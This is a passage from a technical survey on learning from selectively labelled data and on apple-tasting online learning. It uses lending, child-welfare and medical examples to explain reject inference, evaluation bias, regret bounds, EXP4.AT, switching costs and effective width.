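De-Arteaga and colleagues treat unanimous rejection as evidence of a negative outcome. They fit a model of the human decisions, which are recorded for every case. If a case's estimated chance of acceptance is below a small ε, they record it as a true negative. They then use weighting to correct the remaining data, where overlap holds.

They tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A call counts as accepted if it is investigated, and the label is whether the authorities removed the child from home within 730 days. The data cover 83,311 referrals and more than 800 variables. With ε at 0.05, the added labels did not change overall performance, probably because the call workers' decisions to dismiss a call were seldom predictable enough to qualify.

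In a second version of the data, De-Arteaga and colleagues altered the decisions and labels so that workers confidently and correctly dismissed many more calls. A model trained only on investigated calls made serious errors on some of the dismissed calls, and the added labels corrected them. Tests on investigated calls alone did not reveal these errors. Because the researchers altered the data to make the experts right, the experiment shows what the method can do in that case.

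*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the method for data in which usually only one worker assesses each case. The method predicts what workers would decide, then estimates how much each worker's past decisions influence the prediction. It does not count a confident prediction as agreement if the prediction depends on only one or two workers. On the hotline data, it identified calls that workers consistently treated as high-risk although the child was unlikely to be removed. A model that learned from both the workers' decisions and the observed outcomes became more precise on these calls.

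The method treats agreement among experts as a sign that they are correct. According to the same paper, the data cannot confirm this, because experts may share a mistaken belief or a prejudice. For example, if every loan officer refused applicants from one neighbourhood, the method would label them all as defaulters, and a model trained on those labels would learn the same prejudice. The paper suggests comparing the labels across demographic groups, which can give a warning sign but not proof.

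Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes case by case. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients who had suffered cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, a decision to limit treatment or another fatal complication made it impossible to know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. Three to five clinicians reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance of recovery. Models that ranked the other patients about equally well gave quite different probabilities for these 1,429, a difference that a test on known outcomes would have missed. Training the study's own model to agree with the clinicians generally made it less accurate on patients with known outcomes. The clinicians' estimates are opinions, so closer agreement with them is not necessarily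 an improvement.

### Pseudo-labels

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, consider medical records that count untested patients as healthy, which is like recording every rejected applicant as a defaulter. If doctors test one group less often, a model trained on such records underestimates how common illness is in that group. Their method adapts expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing missing values and refitting a model to the guesses.

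1. Train a model on tested patients only. Train a second model to estimate each patient's probability of being tested, t, from their features and group.
2. Give every untested patient the first model's prediction, Q, as a provisional label, or *pseudo-label*. Tested patients keep their results.
3. Refit the first model to all the labels, with an added penalty. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions settle.

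For an untested patient whose new prediction is ŷ, the penalty is −Q log(1 − ŷt). It grows with ŷ, and faster when t is high, so it lowers predictions most for patients whom doctors would usually have tested. With a pseudo-label of 0.5, one refit on a single untested patient gives a prediction of about 0.37 if t is 0.8 and 0.47 if t is 0.2. Repeated refits on that patient alone would drive the prediction to zero, but the tested patients prevent this because the same model also has to fit their results.

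The method assumes that illness depends only on the recorded features, while testing depends on those features and the patient's group. Hidden information breaks this assumption. Chang and Wiens chose the method over weighting partly because it does not divide by small probabilities, but it still needs overlap. At t = 0 the penalty is constant, and the refit returns the guess it was given.

On simulated data and a partly simulated sepsis task built from hospital records, the method reduced the difference in performance between groups and ranked patients about as well as the alternatives. A lender would need to recalibrate the method's probabilities before applying a break-even cutoff, because the added term counts each observed positive twice. If everyone is tested and the true rate is 70 percent, the fitted probability is 1.4/1.7, or 82 percent.

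### Why tests on accepted applicants mislead

A lender will usually test any of these repairs on applicants its officers accepted, because those are the people whose outcomes it has. Coston and colleagues measured the resulting error with data from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Their sample has 7,414 personal loan applications, of which the bank funded 44.9 percent. Within five months, 2.0 percent of the funded loans had defaulted. Without further assumptions, the default rate for all the applications could be anything from 0.9 to 56 percent. Applicants from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7 percent of all applications but 19.7 percent of the funded ones.

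The real outcomes of unfunded applicants are unknown, so Coston and colleagues simulated them. They estimated the probabilities of funding and default from a separate sample of applications, drew simulated decisions and outcomes from those estimates, and hid the outcomes of applicants who were rejected in the simulation. They could then score each model on funded applicants and on all applicants.

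Testing only on funded applicants understated every model's gap in average predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions. It also overstated AUC for models trained only on funded applicants and for a method that reweights those applicants. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When tested on the full pool, models trained with reject inference had a higher AUC than all the models trained only on funded applicants.

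The artificial funding decisions depended only on recorded features, so hidden information did not cause these errors. This design also favoured reject inference, because it ensured that the method's main assumption held.

Fairness measures based on outcomes can be even less informative. Two groups might each have 1,000 applicants, 700 of whom would repay. If a lender accepts 500 people from the first group, of whom 450 repay, and 100 from the second, of whom 90 repay, the repayment rate among accepted applicants is 90 percent in both groups. Yet the lender has rejected 250 applicants from the first group who would have repaid, and 610 from the second. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a related problem in training. A policy trained to equalise repayment rates between groups, but scored only on accepted people, can meet that goal through its choice of whom to accept,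 without the groups as a whole becoming any more equal.

### A model that ranks untested patients backwards

Hidden information can inflate a model's score, and it can also make the model rank untested people worse than chance. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The training label was whether a patient needed a blocked artery reopened or bypassed, which doctors learn only by passing a catheter into the heart. Among patients who had this test, the models' AUC was between 0.740 and 0.770. Among untested patients, their AUC for predicting a serious cardiac event within 30 days was between 0.381 and 0.478, below the 0.5 expected from random ranking.

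Some forms of heart disease do not show on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG gets the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, those with a normal ECG therefore have a high rate of disease.

The testing probabilities in Schubert and colleagues' simulation show how strong this can be. Suppose that 10 percent of patients at every level of ECG abnormality have disease that is invisible on the ECG. Among the other patients, visible disease affects 5 percent of those with the most normal ECGs and 35 percent of those with the most abnormal.

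| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible disease, tested patients | 40% | 10% |
| Any disease, tested patients | 43% | 42% |
| Any disease, untested patients | 7% | 42% |

A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would rate the most normal ECGs as slightly riskier than the most abnormal ones. In the simulation, weighting based on the ECG alone did not prevent this reversal. Weighting with the true testing probabilities prevented it, but those probabilities depend on information the model never receives.

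The real comparison is harder to interpret because the outcome changes along with the population. The models learned to predict a procedure, but the test on untested patients used later cardiac events, which have other causes too. A second experiment makes the explanation more convincing. Schubert and colleagues trained models on separate diagnoses from a Chinese hospital and evaluated them on the same untested patients. A model trained on fully blocked arteries, which tend to leave traces on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.709. One trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310, and one trained on a broad diagnosis covering several kinds of disease had 0.517. The explanation fits less well with the AUC of 0.680 for a model trained on a type of heart attack that can also leave the ECG normal.

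Schubert and colleagues recommend training the model on outcomes that can be detected from its inputs, and testing it outside the group that doctors selected. If a lender approved people with thin credit files only after an impressive interview, its records could show the same reversal and make thin files look safe.

### Decisions that the bounds can settle

Some questions can be answered without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. Suppose officers accepted 70 percent of one kind of applicant, and 90 percent of those accepted repaid. Even if none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, 63 percent of all applicants of that kind would have, so rejecting them all would produce more errors than accepting them all.

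*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends this reasoning to fairness. It describes each algorithm by its error rate in each of two groups and by the difference in how it treats them. An algorithm is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no other is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. Missing labels make both the algorithm's position and the frontier uncertain.

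For their main result without assumptions about selection, they measure accuracy by classification errors and unfairness by the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates, which a lender can calculate without knowing any outcomes. They give a test of whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put an existing accept-or-reject algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. If some would, the records aren't enough to determine whether the algorithm is on the frontier.

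This matters in American employment law, where a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests equally well. Liu and colleagues also provide estimates and tests for other measures of accuracy and fairness, but these require overlap and no hidden information. Their October 2026 draft is theoretical, and applications to real data are still to come.

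Records often can't show which of two models has the lower *tail risk*, the average loss over, say, a model's worst 5 percent of cases. Mansouri asks when they can. Suppose a lender sees outcomes for a quarter of a pool of identical applicants, and half of those repaid. One model predicts that everybody defaults and another that everybody repays, so each is wrong on half the observed cases. If all the unseen applicants would default, the first model is wrong about 12.5 percent of the pool and the second about 87.5 percent. If they would all repay, the figures swap. With a limit Γ on the odds, Mansouri calculates the exact range of tail risk for each model, then widens it to allow for sampling error. If the ranges don't overlap, the model with the lower range is safer under every possibility within that limit.

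When they do overlap, Mansouri's method ranks the missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove per dollar. An outcome ranks high if Γ allows a wide range for its probability, if the model's large losses depend on it, and if it is cheap to obtain. In experiments that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16 percent of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61 percent of the estimated uncertainty for one model at a fixed loss threshold, compared with 16 percent when the same share was recovered at random.

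The method recovers outcomes that were recorded elsewhere. A hospital can often trace patients who went elsewhere for treatment, and a lender may be able to find out how rejected applicants handled loans from its competitors. But if every lender turned an applicant down, no repayment record exists.

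## Accepting at random to learn: algorithms and their cost

A lender can find out whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. A greedy learner can therefore keep rejecting a kind of applicant it wrongly expects to default, because it never sees the outcomes that would correct it. Accepting some applicants at random avoids this problem, since the lender eventually sees outcomes for every kind of applicant, but it also leads to more defaults. How many more depends on whom the lender accepts at random, how often, and how it uses the outcomes.

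### Accept everyone, then choose a rule

In the simplest scheme, usually called explore-then-commit, the lender accepts every applicant for n rounds. It then picks the rule in H that would have made the fewest errors on those n people and uses it for the remaining rounds. This works only if applicants come from a fixed population, since otherwise the first n reveal little about the others.

Each exploration round adds at most one error to regret, so n rounds add at most n. The cost after that depends on how far the chosen rule falls short of the best one. A rule that came top among N candidates on a small sample probably had some luck there, so its error rate on the sample understates its true error rate. By a standard consequence of Hoeffding's inequality, the average understatement is at most √(ln N / 2n). The best rule's error rate on the sample is correct on average, and the chosen rule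 did at least as well on that sample. The chosen rule therefore makes at most √(ln N / 2n) more errors per applicant than the best rule, on average, and

Regret ≤ n + T√(ln N / 2n).

A longer exploration phase raises the first term and lowers the second. The bound is smallest when n = ½T^(2/3)(ln N)^(1/3), where it equals 1.5 T^(2/3)(ln N)^(1/3). With 1,000 rules and 10,000 applicants, the lender accepts the first 442 and its regret is at most 1,326.

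Bechavod and colleagues use this scheme as a baseline that better algorithms should beat. Both phases are wasteful. In the first, the lender keeps accepting people whom every plausible rule would reject. In the second, the lender keeps making loans and seeing their outcomes but no longer learns from them.

### Overriding some rejections

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long spread exploration over all rounds. Their method converts a full-information learner into one that works with one-sided feedback. It assumes the realizable setting and a deterministic learner that would make at most M₊ false positives and M₋ false negatives if it were given every label. Each round runs as follows.

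1. Ask the learner for its decision on the applicant.
2. If the learner accepts, accept. If it rejects, accept anyway with probability p.
3. After an acceptance, show the learner the label. After a rejection, leave the learner exactly as it was, as though the applicant had never arrived.

The learner works through a shorter sequence of applicants, all of them labelled, and its guarantee holds on that sequence. In their proof, Raman and colleagues count the lender's errors by type. The learner sees its mistake whenever it accepts someone who defaults, so it makes this error at most M₊ times. Overriding correct rejections adds at most pT errors on average.

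That leaves the good applicants whom the lender turns away without finding out. Whenever the learner wrongly rejects someone, the lender has a probability p of overriding the decision and exposing the mistake. It takes 1/p wrong rejections on average to expose one, and the learner cannot make more than M₋ that come to light. On average, then, it makes at most M₋/p wrong rejections in total, and

Expected errors ≤ M₊ + pT + M₋/p.

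Setting p = √(M₋/T) makes the last two terms equal and minimises the bound, which becomes M₊ + 2√(TM₋). The table shows the case of 10,000 applicants and a learner with M₊ = 20 and M₋ = 4.

| Override probability p | Learner's false positives | Overrides | Wrong rejections | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 50 | 800 | 870 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 420 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1,000 | 40 | 1,060 |

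With full information the same learner would make at most 24 errors, so nearly all of the 420 is the price of missing feedback.

False negatives matter far more than false positives in this bound, because M₋ is multiplied by T and M₊ is not. A more lenient learner with M₊ = 100 and M₋ = 1 would make up to 101 errors under full information, four times as many as the first learner. After conversion, its bound is 100 + 2√10,000 = 300, lower than the first learner's 420. A lender choosing a learner to convert should therefore prefer one that errs towards acceptance.

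By contrast, the best p is lower when a default loses more than a repaid loan earns. In the earlier example, a repaid loan earns 10 and a default loses 90, so a bad override costs nine times as much as a missed good applicant. The best p falls by a factor of three, to about 0.0067. The lender then makes at most 67 overrides on average, and its expected profit is at most 13,800 below that of a perfect rule. Of that maximum, 1,800 comes from the learner's own false positives, 6,000 from bad overrides and 6,000 from missed good applicants.

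The formula for p uses the horizon T, which a lender may not know. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020), which is mainly about other methods, describes the conversion with an override probability that decays over time. This version is easy to analyse. If p is √(M₋/t) in round t, the expected number of overrides is at most 2√(TM₋). Because p never drops below √(M₋/T), the expected number of wrong rejections is still at most √(TM₋). The bound becomes M₊ + 3√(TM₋), or 620 in the example.

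No method can avoid the √T growth in general. Helmbold and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which Raman and colleagues restate. Suppose every deterministic full-information learner makes at least M₊ false positives or at least M₋ false negatives on some sequence. Then every learner with one-sided feedback, randomized or not, makes at least ½ min{½√(TM₋), M₊} expected errors on some sequence. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that randomness is unnecessary in the realizable setting by giving a deterministic learner whose errors grow almost as slowly.

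The conversion limits the number of false negatives only in the realizable setting. If repayment is partly random, even a good learner keeps wrongly rejecting people, so M₋ has no fixed limit.

### EXP4.AT: weighting the rules by their record

Raman and colleagues' algorithm EXP4.AT works in the agnostic setting, on any sequence of applicants. It keeps a weight on each of N rules and lowers the weights of rules that prove wrong. A number η, between 0 and ½, controls both how fast the weights change and how much the lender explores.

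1. Start with a weight of 1/N on every rule.
2. When an applicant arrives, add up the weights of the rules that would accept. Call the total a.
3. Accept with probability p = (1 − η)a + η. The probability is therefore never below η, even if every rule would reject.
4. After an acceptance, assign an estimated loss of 1/p to each rule that was wrong about this applicant and 0 to each rule that was right. After a rejection, assign 0 to all of them.
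5. Multiply each rule's weight by e^(−η × estimated loss), rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, and go to the next applicant.

Step 4 uses inverse-probability weighting, so a wrong rule's estimated loss averages 1, its true loss. Accepting an applicant reveals the loss from either decision, so the lender can update the rules that advised rejection as well as those that advised acceptance.

For N = 1,000 rules and T = 10,000 applicants, Raman and colleagues' choice of η = √(ln N / 2T) is 0.0186. If rules holding 10 percent of the weight would accept an applicant, the lender accepts with probability of about 0.117. If the lender accepts and the applicant repays, each rule that would have rejected the applicant gets an estimated loss of 8.6 and keeps 85 percent of its weight before rescaling. The accepting rules' share of the weight then rises from 10 to 11.5 percent. If the applicant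 defaults, that share falls to 8.7 percent. If the lender rejects the applicant, the weights stay the same.

Raman and colleagues prove that the expected number of errors exceeds that of the best rule by at most 3√(T ln N), or about 788 here. With full information, a standard weighting algorithm guarantees at most √(T ln N / 2), or about 186. The bound under one-sided feedback is about four times as large, but both bounds grow like √T. In the realizable setting, by contrast, the number of errors can stay bounded as T increases with full information but can grow like √T when feedback is missing.

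An employer with a pile of applications can choose which candidate to consider next. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* analyses this case, using EXP4.AT as a component, and shows that when no rule is perfect, the best achievable regret still grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

### Why rare observations do not ruin the estimates

With a minimum acceptance probability of 0.0186, a single outcome can count almost 54 times. Estimates that jumpy might seem likely to overwhelm the algorithm. The proof bounds regret by

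ln N / η + ηT + ηT.

The first term arises because the algorithm starts with equal weights and needs time to favour the best rule. The second comes from the forced acceptances, and the third from noise in the estimated losses. Surprisingly, this noise adds only η per round, as if 1/p were never large.

Adding the same amount to every rule's loss leaves the rescaled weights unchanged, so only differences between rules matter here. The relevant noise is therefore the variance of the estimated losses across the rules, counting each rule according to its weight. Ignoring the small forced part of p, the rules that would accept an applicant hold a share p of the weight and the others hold 1 − p. When the lender sees an outcome, one group gets a loss of 1/p and the other gets 0, so the variance is p(1 − p)/p² = (1 − p)/p. The lender sees an outcome only with probability p, so the average variance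 is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1.

At p = 0.02, for example, an acceptance produces a variance of 49 but happens only one time in 50, so the average is 0.98. A correction can be large only when nearly all the weight is on one side. When the rules split evenly, the lender accepts about half the time, so no large corrections are needed.

The minimum probability is still needed because the variance calculation is valid only for updates of limited size. It caps the estimated loss at 1/η, so no single outcome can reduce a rule's weight, before rescaling, to less than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its previous value. Setting η to √(ln N / 2T) makes ln N / η and 2ηT equal, and their sum is 2√(2T ln N), slightly less than the stated bound.

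### Using a bandit algorithm instead

Because the bound depends on the logarithm of N, it rises slowly as rules are added. Suppose each rule accepts anyone who meets every requirement on a list, and the list can be any selection from 30 possible requirements. That gives over a billion rules, yet the bound for 10,000 applicants rises only to 1,368. However, keeping a weight up to date for every rule would take a lot of computation.

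Some contextual bandit algorithms avoid the need to keep a separate weight for each rule. A lender can use one of them with Bechavod and colleagues' reduction, which replaces the usual losses with altered ones that the lender knows even after rejecting an applicant. The reduction rescales these losses and passes them to the algorithm.

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 0 | 1 |
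| **Reject** | ½ | ½ |

In the earlier example, a lender made 140 errors on 1,000 applicants, 300 of whom would default, and the best rule made 100. The lender accepted 60 people who defaulted and rejected 320 people in all, so its reported losses total 60 + 320/2 = 220. The best rule's total is (100 + 300)/2 = 200. The bandit algorithm's regret is therefore 220 − 200 = 20, half the lender's regret in errors, which is 140 − 100 = 40.

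Bechavod and colleagues use this reduction with a bandit algorithm that calls an ordinary training routine to find the rule with the lowest weighted error on a dataset. When applicants come from a fixed population, the algorithm has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and its running time is polynomial in T, not counting time spent in the routine. Their algorithm also has to treat two groups fairly while it explores.

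Using an ordinary bandit algorithm is convenient but gives a weaker guarantee, because the algorithm does not use what an acceptance reveals about rejection. EXP4, the bandit algorithm that EXP4.AT is named after, has a regret bound of 2√(T ln N) with two actions, and the reduction doubles this to 4√(T ln N). The table compares the bounds for 1,000 rules.

| Method | Applicants | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
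|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | fixed population | 1,326 | 28,567 |
| EXP4 through the reduction | any sequence | 1,051 | 10,513 |
| EXP4.AT | any sequence | 788 | 7,885 |
| Full information | any sequence | 186 | 1,858 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and actual regret may be much lower for any of the methods.

### Why accepting is a cheap way to learn

Some forms of feedback make √T regret impossible. In *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011) compare apple tasting with label-efficient prediction, in which a spam filter gets feedback only by requesting the correct label from the user, and each request counts as much as an error. They show that the lowest achievable regret grows like √T for apple tasting, up to logarithmic factors, and like T^(2/3) for the filter. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret over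 a million rounds would be 1,000 for apple tasting and 10,000 for the filter.

The difference comes from how many extra errors the lender must make to get a label when the decision is close. Suppose a group of applicants repays with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. The lender needs roughly 1/ε² outcomes to find out which. If the true probability is ½ − ε, accepting an applicant causes only 2ε more expected errors than rejecting them, so getting these outcomes adds about 2/ε errors. Choosing wrongly in all T rounds would add 2εT. The two totals are equal when ε is 1/√T, and each is then about 2√T. Learning adds fewer errors than this when ε is larger, and choosing wrongly throughout adds fewer when ε is smaller.

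A filter that must query to see labels gets no such reduction. Whatever the share of spam, one of its two predictions is wrong at most half the time, so a query adds at least half an error compared with that prediction. Querying 1/ε² labels therefore adds at least 1/(2ε²) errors. This matches the loss from a wrong choice when ε is around T^(−1/3), and both are then of order T^(2/3).

Explore-then-commit has the same growth rate because it treats acceptances as queries that each carry a penalty. It accepts everyone for a period fixed in advance, including applicants it could already classify as bad risks.

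Antos and colleagues turn the comparison into a general test for games with two possible outcomes. The test lists the actions that can be the best choice for some repayment rate, ordered from low rates to high. If the list has at least two actions and no two neighbours are both uninformative, regret of order √T is achievable. If two neighbours are both uninformative but some action reveals the outcome, the rate is T^(2/3). The theorem excludes some degenerate games. A lender's list is "reject, accept", and accepting is informative, so the lender can achieve √T. The filter's list contains only its two predictions, both uninformative, because querying is never the best choice. Querying does reveal the outcome, so the filter's rate is T^(2/3).

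By this test, an extra option can make a lender's problem harder. Suppose the lender can also use a specialist who always makes the right decision, charges the equivalent of 0.3 errors per applicant and never reports back. Rejection is then best for groups that repay less than 30 percent of the time, the specialist for groups between 30 and 70 percent, and acceptance above that. To learn which side of 30 percent a group is on, the lender has to make loans to people who repay about 30 percent of the time. Each such loan costs about 0.4 errors more than rejection or the specialist would, even when those two are almost equally good, so regret grows like T^(2/3).

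*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) later completed the classification for adversarial games with any finite number of actions and outcomes. According to *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), apple tasting belongs to the √T class whether outcomes are random or chosen by an adversary.

*Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) reaches the same division by drawing each action as a point, with an arrow from one action to another if taking the first reveals the loss of the second. An action has a loop if it reveals its own loss. Regret of order √T is possible, up to logarithmic factors, if every action either has a loop or receives arrows from all the other actions. The accept-or-reject problem meets this condition because acceptance has a loop and rejection receives an arrow from acceptance, the only other action. The email problem does not, because neither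 prediction reveals its own loss or the other's.

EXP4.AT adapts Exp3.G, an algorithm from the same paper. Over 10,000 rounds, Exp3.G explores 1 percent of the time in apple tasting and about 4.8 percent in the email problem, which is harder and requires more exploration.

### When every change of course costs money

EXP4.AT may accept one applicant, reject the next and accept the one after. Switching like this usually costs nothing extra for individual loans, but some decisions are expensive to reverse. For example, a bank that opens a lending programme for restaurant owners has to train staff and advertise, and closing the programme also costs money.

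In *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*, Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues study learners that incur a penalty of 1 each time they change actions, on top of their usual losses. With full information, regret still grows like √T. In a general bandit problem, where the loss of one action reveals nothing about another, it rises to T^(2/3), because a learner can compare two actions only by switching between them, and each switch adds a penalty. They prove that regret in apple tasting stays at √T, even though a lender that is rejecting everybody has to switch to acceptance to learn anything. They also provide a formal version of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

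Earlier methods took the informative action for a period fixed in advance, which leads to regret of order T^(2/3). In the new method, *comparison probing*, the length of each period depends on the outcomes seen. It works as follows for a bank deciding whether to lend to one kind of customer.

1. Start with the programme closed, rejecting everyone.
2. While it is closed, open it before each new applicant with a small probability κ. This begins a probe.
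3. During a probe, accept everyone and count repayments and defaults since the probe began.
4. Continue for as long as repayments outnumber defaults. As soon as they do not, close the programme and return to step 2.

If the first borrower defaults, the probe ends at once, and the bank has made one more error than if it had stayed closed. If the first repays and the second defaults, the probe ends with the same number of errors as staying closed. A completed probe therefore adds at most one error and two switches, or 3 in total. The bank starts at most κT probes on average, so its regret compared with rejecting everyone is at most 3κT.

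Compared with accepting everyone, the bank's loss comes from the time it spends closed. Suppose repayments exceed defaults by 50 over the whole horizon. Then there must be at least 50 moments at which a probe would never end, because the lead of repayments over defaults has to climb by 50 overall and can rise by only one at a time. Each such moment that the bank misses costs it at most one error. It has a probability κ of opening at each, so on average it misses at most 1/κ of them before a permanent probe begins. Adding the probes and switches gives

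Regret ≤ 1/κ + 3κT,

which is 2√(3T) when κ = 1/√(3T). For 10,000 applicants, κ is 0.0058 and the bound is 346, including the switching charges.

Probing lets a lender recover from mistakenly rejecting the group that repays 70 percent of the time. Each probe has a 40 percent chance of never ending, so the bank needs 2.5 probes on average. It turns away about 430 people while it waits, which adds about 172 expected errors. A greedy lender that had stopped accepting the group would make 4,000 extra errors over the same horizon. If the group repays only 30 percent of the time, the bank starts about 57 probes. Most end with the first borrower, and together they add about 40 errors and require about 114 switches.

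The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes fixed in advance, so it also covers a group that becomes creditworthy after a recession.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that, with more than two actions, regret can stay of order √T when the learner is penalized for switching if and only if every pair of actions includes one that reveals the losses of both. A separate action that reveals every loss is not enough. If two actions each reveal only their own loss, the learner has to leave both to compare them, and regret rises to order T^(2/3).

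All these switching results measure regret against a single fixed action. A lender can instead aim for the best decision in each of m applicant segments, a more demanding benchmark, by running comparison probing separately in each segment with κ set for its number of applicants. Regret against this benchmark is at most 2√(3Tm). For 10,000 applicants, the bound is 1,095 with 10 segments and 10,954 with 1,000 segments. The second figure exceeds the number of applicants, so with that many segments the guarantee is useful only if something learned about one segment also applies to others.

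## Which classification rules can be learned, and how fast

EXP4.AT's guarantee depends on the number of rules, so it gives no bound for an infinite rule class. Size is also a poor guide to how hard a class is to learn, since two classes that are mirror images of each other have the same size but can differ in difficulty.

Suppose applicants come in types numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and everyone of the same type has the same label. Each rule in the "one good type" class accepts exactly one type, and each rule in the "one bad type" class rejects exactly one. In either case, some rule in the class is perfect, but the lender doesn't know which.

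With full information, the lender makes at most one error on either class. If one type is good, it rejects everyone until it sees a label of 1, which identifies the good type. If one type is bad, it accepts everyone until an applicant defaults.

One-sided feedback makes no difference for the "one bad type" class, because the lender's only error is to accept a bad applicant, whose outcome it sees. In the "one good type" class, a lender that rejects everyone sees no outcomes, so it can't find the good type. It has to test types by accepting applicants, and nearly every test is an error. The table shows how many errors this causes when 10,000 applicants are divided evenly among different numbers of types, which may or may not include the good type.

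| Types | Applicants per type | Most errors if the lender tests each type once | Most errors if it rejects everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |

Testing causes few errors when there are few types, as does ignoring every type when there are many. The hardest case is in the middle, with √T types of √T applicants each, where either policy can lead to about √T errors.

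### Littlestone dimension

The standard measure of how hard a class is to learn with full information is the *Littlestone dimension*, which is defined using a tree of possible applicants. The top node holds the first applicant, and each node has a left branch for label 0 and a right branch for label 1 that lead to the next applicant. In a complete tree of depth d, every path passes through d applicants. A class H *shatters* the tree if, for every path, some rule in H gives exactly the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension L is the depth of the deepest complete tree that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters arbitrarily deep complete trees. Nick Littlestone introduced it in 1987 and later worked on the first apple-tasting papers.

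An adversary can use a shattered tree of depth d to force errors. It presents the applicant at the top, waits for the decision, declares that decision wrong, and follows the branch for the opposite label to the next applicant. A deterministic learner makes d errors in d rounds, and some rule in H still fits every label.

Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than L errors, where L is the Littlestone dimension of the class of rules. It keeps the rules that fit all the labels so far, divides them into those that would accept the new applicant and those that would reject, and predicts the decision of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. If the surviving rules have dimension d, the two groups cannot both have dimension d, because joining their shattered trees under the new applicant would make a shattered tree of depth d + 1. Every error therefore lowers the dimension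 of the surviving rules by at least one.

Both mirror-image classes have L = 1. If only one type is good, a label of 1 leaves just one rule consistent with the data, and that rule determines the next applicant's label. The same is true of a label of 0 if only one type is bad.

L is infinite if the income cutoff can be any number. The adversary can always send an applicant whose income is halfway between the highest income of anyone who has defaulted and the lowest of anyone who has repaid, because possible cutoffs remain on both sides. If the cutoff must come from a list of 1,000, the adversary can halve the remaining cutoffs for only nine rounds, so L = 9.

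### Apple trees and effective width

The Littlestone dimension treats the two labels alike, so it cannot distinguish the mirror-image classes. Raman and colleagues replace the complete tree with an asymmetric one, called an *apple tree*. An apple tree of width w and depth d is a complete tree of depth d with every path cut off as soon as it contains w labels of 1.

An apple tree of width 1 and depth 3 has only four paths. The "one good type" class shatters such a tree when its nodes hold applicants of types 1, 2 and 3.

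| Path | Rule that fits it |
|---|---|
| Type 1 repays | type 1 is good |
| Type 1 defaults, type 2 repays | type 2 is good |
| Types 1 and 2 default, type 3 repays | type 3 is good |
| Types 1, 2 and 3 all default | type 4 is good |

The same construction works at any depth because, however many types have defaulted, the next could still be the good one. The "one bad type" class cannot shatter even a tree of width 1 and depth 2, because only one rule is consistent with the first default.

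Let AL_w be the depth of the deepest apple tree of width w that H shatters. The *effective width* W is the smallest w for which AL_w is finite. For "one bad type", AL₁ = 1, so W = 1. For "one good type", AL₁ is infinite, but AL₂ = 1 because an apple tree of width 2 and depth 2 is a complete tree, and this class shatters no complete tree deeper than 1. So W = 2.

When AL₁ is finite, the lender can learn without randomness by accepting everyone whom at least one surviving rule would accept. The lender then never wrongly rejects anyone, and each default lowers AL₁ for the surviving rules by at least one, so the lender makes at most AL₁ errors. In a finite class of N rules, each default rules out at least one rule, so the lender can make at most N − 1 errors. Every finite class therefore has W = 1.

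### The three rates

For the realizable setting, Raman and colleagues prove that the best achievable expected number of errors on the worst sequence lies between

⅛ min{max(√((W − 1)T), L), T} and AL_W + 2√((W − 1)T).

It can therefore grow with T in only three ways.

| Effective width | Errors as T grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | stay bounded | one bad type, or any finite class |
| W finite and above 1 | grow like √T | one good type |
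| W infinite | grow like T | income cutoffs that can be any number |

With full information, the number of errors is either bounded or linear in T. The effective width W is infinite exactly when the Littlestone dimension is, so every class that is learnable with full information is still learnable with one-sided feedback, though for some classes the number of errors rises from bounded to order √T. Within the √T group, a larger width means more errors. If up to k types can be good, W is k + 1, and the number of errors grows like √(kT).

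### A learner with a limited budget of wrong rejections

The upper bound comes from a full-information learner that makes at most w − 1 false negatives and AL_w false positives. Helmbold and colleagues' conversion adapts this learner to one-sided feedback by overriding some of its rejections at random.

The learner keeps track of the rules that fit the labels so far and a budget b, which starts at w. When these rules disagree about an applicant, the learner accepts if a default would lower AL_b for the rules that would remain, and otherwise rejects. A default after an acceptance therefore lowers AL_b by at least one. A wrong rejection lowers b by one.

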